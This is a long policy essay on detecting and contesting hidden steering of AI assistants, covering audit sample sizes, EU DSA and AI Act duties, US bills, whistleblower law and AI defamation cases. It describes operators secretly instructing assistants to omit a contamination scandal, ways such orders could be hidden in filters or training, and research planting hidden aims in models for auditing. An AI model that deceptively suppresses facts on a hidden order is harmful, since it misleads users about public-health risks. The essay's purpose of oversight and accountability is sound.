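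A difference in the town's case could also have an innocent cause, such as local search results, so the auditor should begin with questions that need no lookup. If everybody in the country gets the same model with the same gap, the test will not detect it.

Published system prompts can help auditors work out why answers changed. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, and anyone can compare their dates with the dates of odd answers. A prompt change on the same day as a change in answers gives an auditor a lead, and if the prompt didn't change, she can look for another cause. Outsiders can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, though. A dated public list of model versions would also help auditors trace changes in answers, even if it gave no details.

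### How many questions it takes

Suppose an operator suppresses the truth in one of every 10,000 answers, and an auditor draws her questions at random from those that people ask. Each question has a 0.9999 chance of missing the problem. The chance that 1,000 questions find it at least once is

1 − 0.9999^1000,

or about 9.5%. To be 95% sure of finding it, she needs enough questions to bring the chance of missing it every time down to 5%. That number is ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000.

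Now suppose a nurse tells her that the assistant says oddly little about solvents in one town's water. If 10% of answers on this topic are affected, the same formula gives 29.

| Share of answers affected | Chance that 1,000 questions find it | Questions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 29 |

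If an expert needs five minutes to check each answer, the nurse's tip reduces the work from 2,500 hours to less than 2.5 hours.

Real audits are smaller than they look by this measure. The broadcasters rated 2,709 answers, but to only 30 common questions. If suppression affected one subject that accounts for one in 10,000 questions, 30 randomly chosen questions would have a 0.3% chance of including one about that subject. The 55,393 trending searches produced 7,583 AI Overviews, which would raise the chance to about 53% if trending searches resembled everything that people ask, but they do not, because so many were about sports.

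The calculation also assumes the auditor recognises every suppressed answer she sees. If she recognises half, she needs twice as many questions. Recognising them is the harder part, because somebody who has never heard of the solvent will read a smooth answer about old pipes and mark it as fine. Software can take over much of the reading. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a language model to check their claims, and it agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. But they gave it the cited pages to check against, and a grader can't notice that an answer omits a fact if it has no information about that fact.

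Finding one bad answer also doesn't prove suppression, because systems often leave things out by accident. Suppose that accidental omissions spoil 14% of answers, the share in which the broadcasters' journalists found too little context, and that suppression raises this to 24% for answers about the town's water. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the auditor would need about 240 answers about this town and 240 about similar towns. A local newspaper could manage that with a little help, but it couldn't manage 30,000.

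Audits therefore depend on someone knowing where to look, because confirming a suspicion takes less work than finding one. The suspicion has to come from a resident, a doctor, a reporter or an employee. If a mediator persuades people that their rash is nothing unusual, they have no reason to alert an auditor.

Official records can partly replace tips. If the inspectorate publishes every reading that exceeds a legal limit, an auditor can ask the assistant about the water in each place listed. This would find the wells without any complaint from the town, but it cannot find a harm that no official has recorded.

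### What outsiders cannot reach

An audit covers only the version of the system that the auditor was shown. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery started each search with a blank browser profile from a data centre in Virginia, so they measured what Google shows there to someone with no search history. They did this because personal history would have blurred the comparison, but Google has data on most of its users. Auditors can build test accounts with invented histories, but they would have to repeat every question for each type of person. Testing five histories in four regions would turn 240 answers into 4,800.

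Operators also change their systems without notice. By the time a careful study appears, the version it tested has often been replaced, and the company can say it has since fixed the problem. Sometimes that is true, and the BBC's two rounds of testing showed real improvement within months. Continuous testing would help, but it needs steady funding even when it finds nothing.

Many operators forbid automated collection of answers in their terms of service. An auditor who follows these terms may have to type every question by hand, and breaking them risks a lawsuit or the loss of her account. Google's website also tries to detect automated visitors. The crawler that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery wrote typed each query letter by letter with random pauses. When Google demanded proof that the visitor was human, the crawler stopped instead of trying to bypass the check, and tried again later, up to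 20 times. Companies have fair reasons for such barriers, since spammers and competitors collect answers too, but the barriers also let a company decide how closely outsiders may examine it.

Someone with enough control over a model might also build in hidden favouritism that outside tests would miss. Examining the model's internal activity can help reveal it. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) used this approach to recover hidden aims that they had planted in two small models.

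Inside access would also help with simpler cases. An auditor who could read the operator's record of changes might need only an afternoon to find the order to leave out the wells, or the spam filter that discarded the inspectorate's pages. She could also see whether the omission was deliberate, which she can't learn by questioning the system from outside.

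## Legal duties to disclose, and disclosure by insiders

Operators rarely choose to show outsiders their records of changes. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online services, requires the largest services to disclose some of how they work to regulators, auditors and researchers. American law requires much less, so the public there depends more on what companies disclose voluntarily and what employees risk revealing.

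### How ChatGPT became a search engine in law

The DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE) on 31 August 2026. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had held that status before, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

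Lawyers had argued for years about whether a chatbot could be a search engine. Under the DSA, a search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject, and returns results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued that ChatGPT plainly does this when it looks things up, because it finds information across the web and its results differ from a list of links only in presentation. A recital in the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law, also mentions chatbots that search the web. Lorente and Gardhouse also argued that ChatGPT performs the same service when it answers from its training alone. That claim is harder to accept, because such an answer involves no search of any website and the DSA counts as search users only those who see indexed information.

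Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, objected that even an answer based on a search is more than a search. He wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborated answers. Under that distinction, the law might cover how ChatGPT finds the water readings but not how it words them.

Based on what ChatGPT does, the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. OpenAI did not contest this (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that the platform label would have implied that a chatbot's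 answers are somebody else's material.

### Which answers the duties cover

The designation may not cover everything ChatGPT tells people. For example, Stan, drawing on Politico's reporting, said that the DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of local election candidates, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. According to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* (2026), Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who worked on the DSA, complained that the chatbot carries risks that the strictest duties don't cover.

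Vermeulen and Lemoine were more hopeful in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". They argued that the chat function could be one of those systems. The Commission may also investigate related systems, but it has not said publicly where it draws the line. MLex reported that a cross-party group of lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two.

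A legal distinction between search and chat would make little sense to a resident. ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some prompts and answers others from its training. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of prompts, far more than Ahrefs found for free users who had not logged in. The same question about tap water might therefore fall under the strict duties one day and not the next. An operator could even avoid those duties on an awkward subject by having the model answer from its training.

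Google's Gemini app and Anthropic's Claude escape these duties because they are not on the list of very large search engines. Grok comes under scrutiny through X, the social network that carries it, which the Commission designated in 2023. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) had already criticised EU law for treating AI search differently depending on whether a company embeds it in a search engine or sells it as a separate app, although people use both to find information.

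A company's size also depends partly on how it counts users. OpenAI counts only users of its search feature, not everyone who chats. The Commission can reject a company's figure, and it put the adult site Stripchat at about 62 million users when the company had declared about 31 million. In October 2026, the EU's General Court accepted the Commission's refusal to apply the discount that produced the lower figure (The Legal 500, *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act*, 2026).

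### What OpenAI will have to show, and when

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months to meet their additional duties, "i.e. by January 2027". News reports differed on the deadline for ChatGPT. PPC Land, for example, put it at the end of December 2026. This may be partly because the four months run from the day the Commission notifies the company, not from the press release. In early December 2026, OpenAI therefore still has only the general duties that the Commission has applied to ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024.

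| Duty | Who sees the result | First date for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Commission and Irish regulator, later the public | January 2027 |
| Report on content moderation | Everyone | End of February 2027 |
| Give data to researchers | Researchers who apply | From January 2027 |
| Keep an archive of advertisements | Everyone | January 2027 |
| Undergo an independent audit | Commission and Irish regulator, later the public | About January 2028 |

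The audit date assumes that OpenAI follows the same calendar as X, whose first audit covered the twelve months to 23 August 2024. A company must publish its risk assessment and audit report within three months of receiving the audit, so the public may have to wait until about April 2028 to read OpenAI's first assessment. The European Commission should get the assessment much earlier because, according to its guidance on audit reports, companies must send it without undue delay.

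The risk assessment is the duty most relevant to AI answers. OpenAI must look for risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and public security, among others. Because the DSA also names media pluralism, Vermeulen and Lemoine argued that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year, and before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), this is likely to be hard for a company that updates its models so often, since regulators have offered little guidance.

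An outside firm then audits the company's compliance. OpenAI chooses the firm, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. But the audit rules, as reproduced by Eurlexa, entitle the auditor to explanations of the relevant algorithms, the data sources and the way the company makes decisions, which is access no outside tester has.

Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including staff of nonprofits, can claim any data that is publicly accessible in the service's interface. It is unclear how useful this second right is for studying chatbots, because ChatGPT's answers, unlike posts on X, are normally private.

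A very large search engine that recommends content must also offer users an option that does not rely on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat suggested that switching off ChatGPT's memory and using a temporary chat might satisfy this, although the system would still adapt to whatever the user revealed during the conversation. Such an option would help accountability by giving users a common version. Two neighbours with profiling off could compare their answers and know that their personal histories had not caused the differences.

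The advertising archive could also reveal how advertisers influence what people see beside an answer. Advertisers give OpenAI hints about the conversations in which they want to appear. If OpenAI had to publish those hints, as Olaizola Rosenblat proposed, residents could learn that the plating company had paid to appear beside questions about skin rashes. OpenAI may argue that the law does not require it to publish them.

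### The record so far

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has imposed three fines, totalling €870 million. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July. Of the three, only X is a service that people use for news, since Temu and AliExpress are online shops.

The Commission fined X over its advertising archive, its sale of "verified" checkmarks to anyone who paid, and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. The decision is a useful precedent for fining companies that keep information from outsiders, even if nobody has shown what that information would reveal. But the fine came two years after the Commission opened the case in December 2023.

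The public reports have been less useful. X published its first audit as *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024). The report omitted every obligation for which the auditor had too little evidence to reach a view, so readers cannot tell from it whether X met those obligations. Companies can also remove confidential information from the public version.

The European Commission refused a request for X's risk assessment, citing its open investigation into X and the company's commercial interests. The applicant complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman asked why the Commission could not release at least part of a document that the DSA requires X to publish in some form.

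Researchers have obtained little so far. PPC Land reported that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for internal data by the end of 2025, and that applicants had withdrawn six. But the detailed rules for such requests had applied only since late October 2025. AlgorithmWatch is now using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites. The result will be a better test than the German figures because it concerns AI answers and a company with years of experience under the DSA.

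### Following one hidden instruction

Suppose the company that owns the metal-plating plant also runs an assistant on the same DSA schedule as ChatGPT. On 1 March 2027, the owner has an engineer add an instruction to the system prompt to leave out the solvent scandal.

This would fall within the DSA's list of risks because it affects public health and people's freedom to receive information, but the law provides only a weak means of detecting it. The company completed its risk assessment in January, and the next is due in January 2028. It would have to do one sooner for a function with a critical impact, but the company is the first to judge whether the impact is critical, and its owner wants the line kept secret.

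The auditor has a better chance of finding the line, and will probably see it if she asks for every version of the system prompt. But she has to check dozens of obligations across a year, and nothing directs her to one town's water. Even if she finds the line, her report is not due until January 2028, and the public might not read the report until April, 13 months after the engineer made the change. The company might also cut the passage from the public version as confidential, though regulators would receive the full report.

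A vetted researcher could request the history of the prompt, but only if she already suspected something and could explain which data she needed. The Commission can demand documents at any time. If a nurse's complaint reached it in April 2027 and an official asked for the prompt's history, the Commission could learn of the line within weeks. A penalty would take much longer. In the Temu case, the fine came nearly 19 months after proceedings opened.

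The DSA would therefore probably expose the instruction after about a year, if at all, unless somebody reported it sooner. Voters in any election held in the meantime would not know about it. Users found Grok's instruction about Elon Musk much faster because xAI let them read the prompt, which the DSA does not expressly require of anyone. A duty to publish system prompts, with a dated list of changes, would cost little and would have exposed this owner's instruction, although a more careful owner could hide the same order in a filter or in the model's training.

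### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and the models inside them. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

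The public gets one useful document from this, a summary of training data that each provider must publish. The Commission's template includes a list of the web domains that supplied the most text. This list could show that a model was trained on Chinese state media. But it would leave out most of the influence that Waight and colleagues found, because most of the text behind that influence came from other websites. Most of the other technical documentation goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model.

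Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, for the most capable models, lists four risks that providers must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and "harmful manipulation". The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, including by deception. An owner's use of a model to hide a scandal arguably fits that description. But testing how persuasive a model is before release would not reveal an instruction that somebody later adds to the prompt.

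Çetin and colleagues see a general gap between the two laws, because a change to a working assistant's instructions does not fit well under either. The AI Act mostly concerns a product's safety before it reaches the market, and the DSA grew out of the supervision of content that users post. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* also warns that the duties under the two laws do not match neatly. Another recital in the AI Act widens the gap by presuming that a model built into a very large search engine meets the corresponding AI Act duties if it is already subject to the DSA's risk rules. A poor risk assessment under the DSA could then excuse the company from doing a better one under the AI Act.

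Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned the use of AI systems with purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The secret order about the solvent could well fall under this ban, because residents would go on drinking the water. An order to hide a politician's affair probably would not, because significant harm would be hard to show. A faulty spam filter would not either, because nobody meant to deceive. The ban gives a regulator grounds to punish the owner, but it does not help anyone find the order.

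### Audits and bills in the United States

Six American companies have promised audits that no law requires. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government is due to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, these deadlines are for putting into practice voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September.

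These audits concern safety and security, but they could also help address hidden steering if the standards covered who may change a system prompt. According to xAI, Grok's February 2025 instruction was possible because one person could change the prompt without a second person's approval. An auditor who tested for that approval requirement would have found the weakness, but the public would benefit only if the auditor could also publish the result.

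By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

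The main provisions of all three concern what a model could do if it were misused or out of control. A model that leaves a scandal out of its answers poses neither danger and could pass every evaluation for them. An evaluator inside the company might find the instruction by chance, but looking for it would not be part of her job. The most relevant federal measure is the FTC's proposed policy on undisclosed distortion, which relies on consumer law rather than AI safety.

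### What an employee may reveal

A tip from an employee who has seen the instruction is faster than any of these routes, because she can tell an auditor or a regulator exactly where to look. But employees who speak up have a lot to lose. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story appeared. Whether the law now protects an employee who speaks up depends on where she works, whom she tells, and which law the hidden instruction breaks.

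California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of the companies that build the most powerful models, but it would not help the engineer in the plating case. Its special protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include an engineer who maintains prompts. Her report would also have to concern a breach of SB 53 itself or a danger arising from "catastrophic risk". That term means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does something like help to build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Leaving out the solvent readings is not one of the listed acts, so it would not qualify even if 60 people fell ill.

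An older California law gives her more protection, covering any employee who tells a government agency or a superior about conduct that she reasonably believes to be illegal. It generally does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper instead. If the company advertises the assistant as neutral, the secret order may deceive consumers, and she could report it on that basis. If the FTC adopted its proposal, her belief would be easier to defend, because the agency would have stated officially that hidden distortion can break federal law.

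In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of certain kinds of EU law that they learn about through their work. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. An employee needs reasonable grounds for believing that her information is true and falls within the directive, not proof of the breach. If she reported the solvent order, she could cite the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques. Her case would be weaker for an order to hide a minor political scandal, because she would have to argue that the order causes significant harm.

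The DSA has no matching clause. An employee who reports that a risk assessment concealed the order would have to connect her report to a field the directive already covers, such as consumer protection. The Commission accepts anonymous tips about DSA breaches, which lowers her risk but gives her no remedy if her employer identifies her.

The directive also allows her to go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, which usually means within three months. She can go public straight away if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as contaminated drinking water. The directive is weak in practice because the engineers who write an American assistant's instructions mostly work in the United States, where their employer is unlikely to fear a European employment tribunal.

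The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, could close part of this gap. It would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security. The engineer could argue that hiding the solvent readings creates such a danger. A colleague who learned of an order to hide a senator's bribes could not easily make that argument, and would need to show that the order itself broke federal law. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

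Most of these protections apply only to disclosures of illegal acts or physical dangers. An owner who openly sells an opinionated assistant and then secretly removes one true story from it may have broken no law and put no one in physical danger. An employee who revealed the removal would be telling the public something it needs to know, at her own risk.

### Trade secrets, spam and political pressure

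Companies object that disclosure gives away what they have built. This argument is weak for system prompts, since xAI and Anthropic have both published theirs and stayed in business. It is much stronger for ranking formulas and detailed lists of training data, which rivals could copy. Under the DSA, regulators get the full reports and the public gets an edited version, and companies can ask for changes to a researcher's request if it would expose trade secrets. This is a reasonable compromise if regulators read what they receive and challenge excessive cuts. The dispute over X's risk assessment suggests that the Commission can also be too protective. EU whistleblower law goes further, making an employee's report lawful even if it contains a trade secret, provided the report meets the law's conditions.

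Disclosure can also help people who want to abuse the system. If OpenAI published the exact signals ChatGPT uses to rate a website's reliability, spammers would imitate them, and the inspectorate's old-fashioned pages might rank even lower. But the public can hold the operator to account without knowing those signals. A dated list of the sources the operator has blocked, with a reason for each, would have shown that the inspectorate's site was missing. A blocked spammer would learn from the list that he needs a new web address, but he could also find that out by asking the chatbot a few questions.

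The most serious objection is that governments could use these laws to suppress information. The DSA requires companies to reduce risks to elections and public security as well as report them, and the body that judges their efforts can impose very large fines. Christoph Schmon of the EFF, quoted in The Insider's *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС*, expects users to benefit from more transparency but warns that the wrong adjustments could harm their freedom of expression and information. Officials embarrassed by the solvent readings might describe them as alarming misinformation and ask the operator what it was doing about the risk, and the operator might then remove them without being ordered to.

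The same danger would exist in the United States if Congress let a regulator block a model's release. A company waiting for approval has a reason not to offend the government that grants it, even if the law protects the company's speech. Foreign governments can also put pressure on regulators. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* reported that the EU has enforced its rules against American companies despite threats of retaliation from Washington. Still, a Commission worried about a trade dispute might enforce them less strictly against an American assistant.

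This is a reason to keep the duty to disclose separate from any duty to change answers. A regulator who can only demand the prompt, its history and the list of blocked sources has much less influence over what the assistant tells people than one who can also call an answer too risky. Publishing the regulator's requests would also help by letting residents see whether an official had asked about the wells and what he had wanted the operator to do.

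## How the public can contest what a mediator does

Suppose a reporter obtains and publishes the hidden instruction that keeps the solvent scandal out of the assistant's answers. Residents now know what happened, but the instruction remains in effect, and a neighbour who asks the assistant about the water tomorrow will still get an answer about old pipes. An auditor with a good list of questions can detect such a distortion, but removing it requires someone who can make the operator act.

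### What a challenge needs

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit made the ability to challenge power central to his theory of freedom. In his view, a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. People rarely give real consent to the powers they live under, so Pettit asked instead whether they can effectively challenge those powers. This ability, called contestability, requires a basis for the challenge, a channel for making it and a forum that will hear it properly.

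Pettit was writing about governments, which people can't easily leave. Users of a small chatbot can stop using it, so they have less need for a right to challenge it. The comparison with government fits better as a mediator becomes more central.

A resident who wants the readings restored first needs notice, because she cannot challenge an omission she does not know about. She also needs standing, a right to have her complaint heard even though she is only one of millions of readers. A body independent of the operator must be able to establish the facts and decide the complaint. The remedy must also change the system, because if the company apologises and pays her £500 but keeps the instruction, her neighbours will still not see the readings.

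### Lawsuits over false answers

Most people who have sued over what an AI system wrote about them have said it was false. Radio host Mark Walters seems to have brought the first such case in the United States, against OpenAI. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit, and its answer falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled against Walters on 19 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Riehl had admitted he did not believe the answer, and that OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

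Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) points out that if warnings like these are enough to defeat a claim, future suits of this kind will fail. Google has made a similar argument in Illinois, telling a federal judge that ordinary users would not take its AI Overviews as fact, according to Law360's *Google* (2026).

A Delaware judge was less willing to end a case early. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI invented a criminal record for him and accusations of sexual assault. Google does not contend that the statements are true. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), the judge let the suit go ahead on 24 July 2026 and postponed deciding the effect of any disclaimers. At this stage, Delaware courts consider only whether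 the alleged facts are conceivable, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win.

The case also shows how much a claimant depends on the operator's records. Starbuck has to prove that other people saw the statements, and his figure of 2,843,917 users came from Google's AI itself. Google replied that he could not reasonably accuse the system of habitually producing falsehoods and then rely on its figure. The judge accepted the figure for now because it might be right, but only Google can check it. Starbuck may also have to prove actual malice, which American law requires of public figures, by showing that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving this, which relies on the chatbot's alleged disclosures about Google, "sensational".

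Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, learned from several customers who cancelled their contracts in late 2024 that Google had told them the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reported that the company first tried Google's correction tools, without success. It sued in March 2025 and put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the claim itself by early December 2026.

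German courts have moved faster. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X posted in reply to a user that Campact, a campaign group, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any. Seven weeks later LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court, banned xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true. The court held the company responsible for what Grok posted. It reasoned that readers would give the posts particular weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

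The fullest ruling so far came from a Munich court on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews had displayed claims that a publishing house was known for dubious business practices and lured customers into subscription traps. The system had apparently confused the publisher with other firms, and none of the linked pages connected it to them. LG München I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's pages. Otherwise the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusation. Google argued that users could check the links. The court answered that an overview reads as a finished answer and the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

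This was an interim injunction, and Google said it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). If the ruling stands, people in Germany will have a much easier case than Walters had. But both German orders only forbid particular statements about particular claimants. They do not require anyone to find out why the system made those statements.

### Why omissions rarely reach a court

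In each of these cases, someone could show a judge a false sentence, but an omission leaves no sentence to show, and the person affected may never hear of it. Campact found Grok's claim because the reply was public on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, and Wolf River was alerted by angry customers. A newspaper whose report on the wells is left out of private answers gets no such warning and sees only that it has fewer visitors.

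A resident who finds out still can't sue for defamation, because the answer about old pipes doesn't accuse her of anything. The Munich publisher could sue because the overview named it. The court also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves, since German law forbids an implied claim only if it is factual and the text forces it on the reader. A looser rule would require speakers to anticipate and reject every possible inference.

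People have sued over being left out. In June 2026 a Texas magistrate judge recommended dismissing a case in which a woman complained that Google showed legal theories she had devised without showing her name. She called this "negligent digital architecture", a claim the magistrate did not find in state or federal law. She had no lawyer, but Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Google Defeats "Negligent Digital Architecture" Claim* (2026) notes that suits over the arrangement of ordinary search results have failed even when plaintiffs had lawyers. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed competition-law claims by the publishers Chegg and Penske Media over AI Overviews, writing that they had only an "expectation" of visitors from Google, according to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*. Penske may file again.

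The plating company can sue the operator if the assistant wrongly reports that it poisoned the wells, but hardly anyone can sue if the assistant leaves out a true report. A cautious operator could therefore lower its legal risk by having the assistant avoid local accusations altogether. No study seems to have measured whether operators do this, but the risk that they will grows as courts make it easier to win lawsuits over false statements. Courts could reduce that risk by protecting operators whose assistants accurately report an official finding and link to it.

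A resident who fell ill might have a better claim, because she could argue that the company had designed a dangerous product, but she could bring it only after drinking the water. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because a platform's design had harmed a child, regardless of its content, though Meta expects to win on appeal. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people suing AI companies will use the same approach.

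### The constitutional limit in the United States

Congress could not easily fix this by ordering assistants to include important local news. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis, but the majority said that a company engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech into its own product, much as a newspaper editor does. A government may not override those choices just because it wants a better balance of views.

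Ten years earlier, a federal judge in New York had applied similar reasoning to an omission. Writers and video producers who supported democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for excluding their work from its results in the United States. The judge dismissed the case, *Zhang v. Baidu*, because the First Amendment protected Baidu's selection. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it concerned almost exactly the kind of suppression that matters here.

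Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers an AI system's answers. The *Moody* majority did not decide whether it covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company leaves the decision to an AI tool. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle.

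Barrett's question has an odd result in the case of the wells. The owner who orders staff to hide the scandal may have the stronger constitutional defence, because he made a deliberate editorial choice. A court might give less protection to the engineer's faulty spam filter, which reflects no view about the wells. The owner could still face a claim for deceiving customers if he had advertised the assistant as neutral.

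The Munich court accepted that Google can rely on freedom of expression, but gave that freedom less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion and nobody at Google had formed it. It considered offering AI search to be mainly a business activity.

The American limit is sensible because officials who could order an assistant to include the inspector's readings could also order it to put the utility's reassuring statement first.

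### Correction and complaint

European data protection law gives people a cheaper option than a lawsuit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company what data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. The company normally has a month to respond, and they can complain to a regulator if it refuses. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

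These rights cover only data about the person who asks, so a resident cannot use them to find out why an answer left out the wells. A company cannot use them either, as the Munich court pointed out. The utility's director might have more use for them, because since 2014 people in the EU have been able to ask search engines to remove certain results from searches for their names. A search engine can refuse if the public has an interest in the information, and it should refuse here, but it would have to decide without hearing from the residents.

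Any user in the EU can complain to a national regulator that a service has breached the Digital Services Act. The act also requires online platforms to run an internal complaint system and to cooperate with outside bodies that settle disputes, but neither duty applies to ChatGPT because it has the status of a search engine. The AI Act adds only a right to complain to the authority that supervises products on the market.

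A complaint can take weeks even with a lawyer's help, as the Munich publisher found. On 2 February 2026 its lawyers wrote to Google by post and email. Google answered the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the first letter, a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, but the court still granted the injunction because Google had not made a binding promise and could not rule out that the old claims would return.

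Wikipedia handles the same kind of dispute publicly. Every article has a public history that records each change, the account that made it and the time. If somebody deletes a sentence about the solvent from the town's article, any reader, harmed or not, can find the deletion, restore the sentence and argue for it on the article's discussion page. If the argument continues, other editors decide, and everyone who opens the article sees the result.

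Contesting edits on Wikipedia works less well for small subjects. Few people watch the article on a small town, so a deletion might stand for months. Employees of the plating company can edit too, although they are supposed to disclose their interest. Editors would reject a resident's own account of her rash because the site's rules call for published sources. But she would have notice, standing, a forum and a remedy without hiring anyone.

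An AI answer has no such history, because the system writes a new one each time. But an operator that published its system prompt and its list of blocked websites could add a page for objections, where the inspectorate's webmaster could ask for his site to be unblocked. Unlike on Wikipedia, the operator would still make the final decision, but it would have to do so in public.

### Leaving for another assistant

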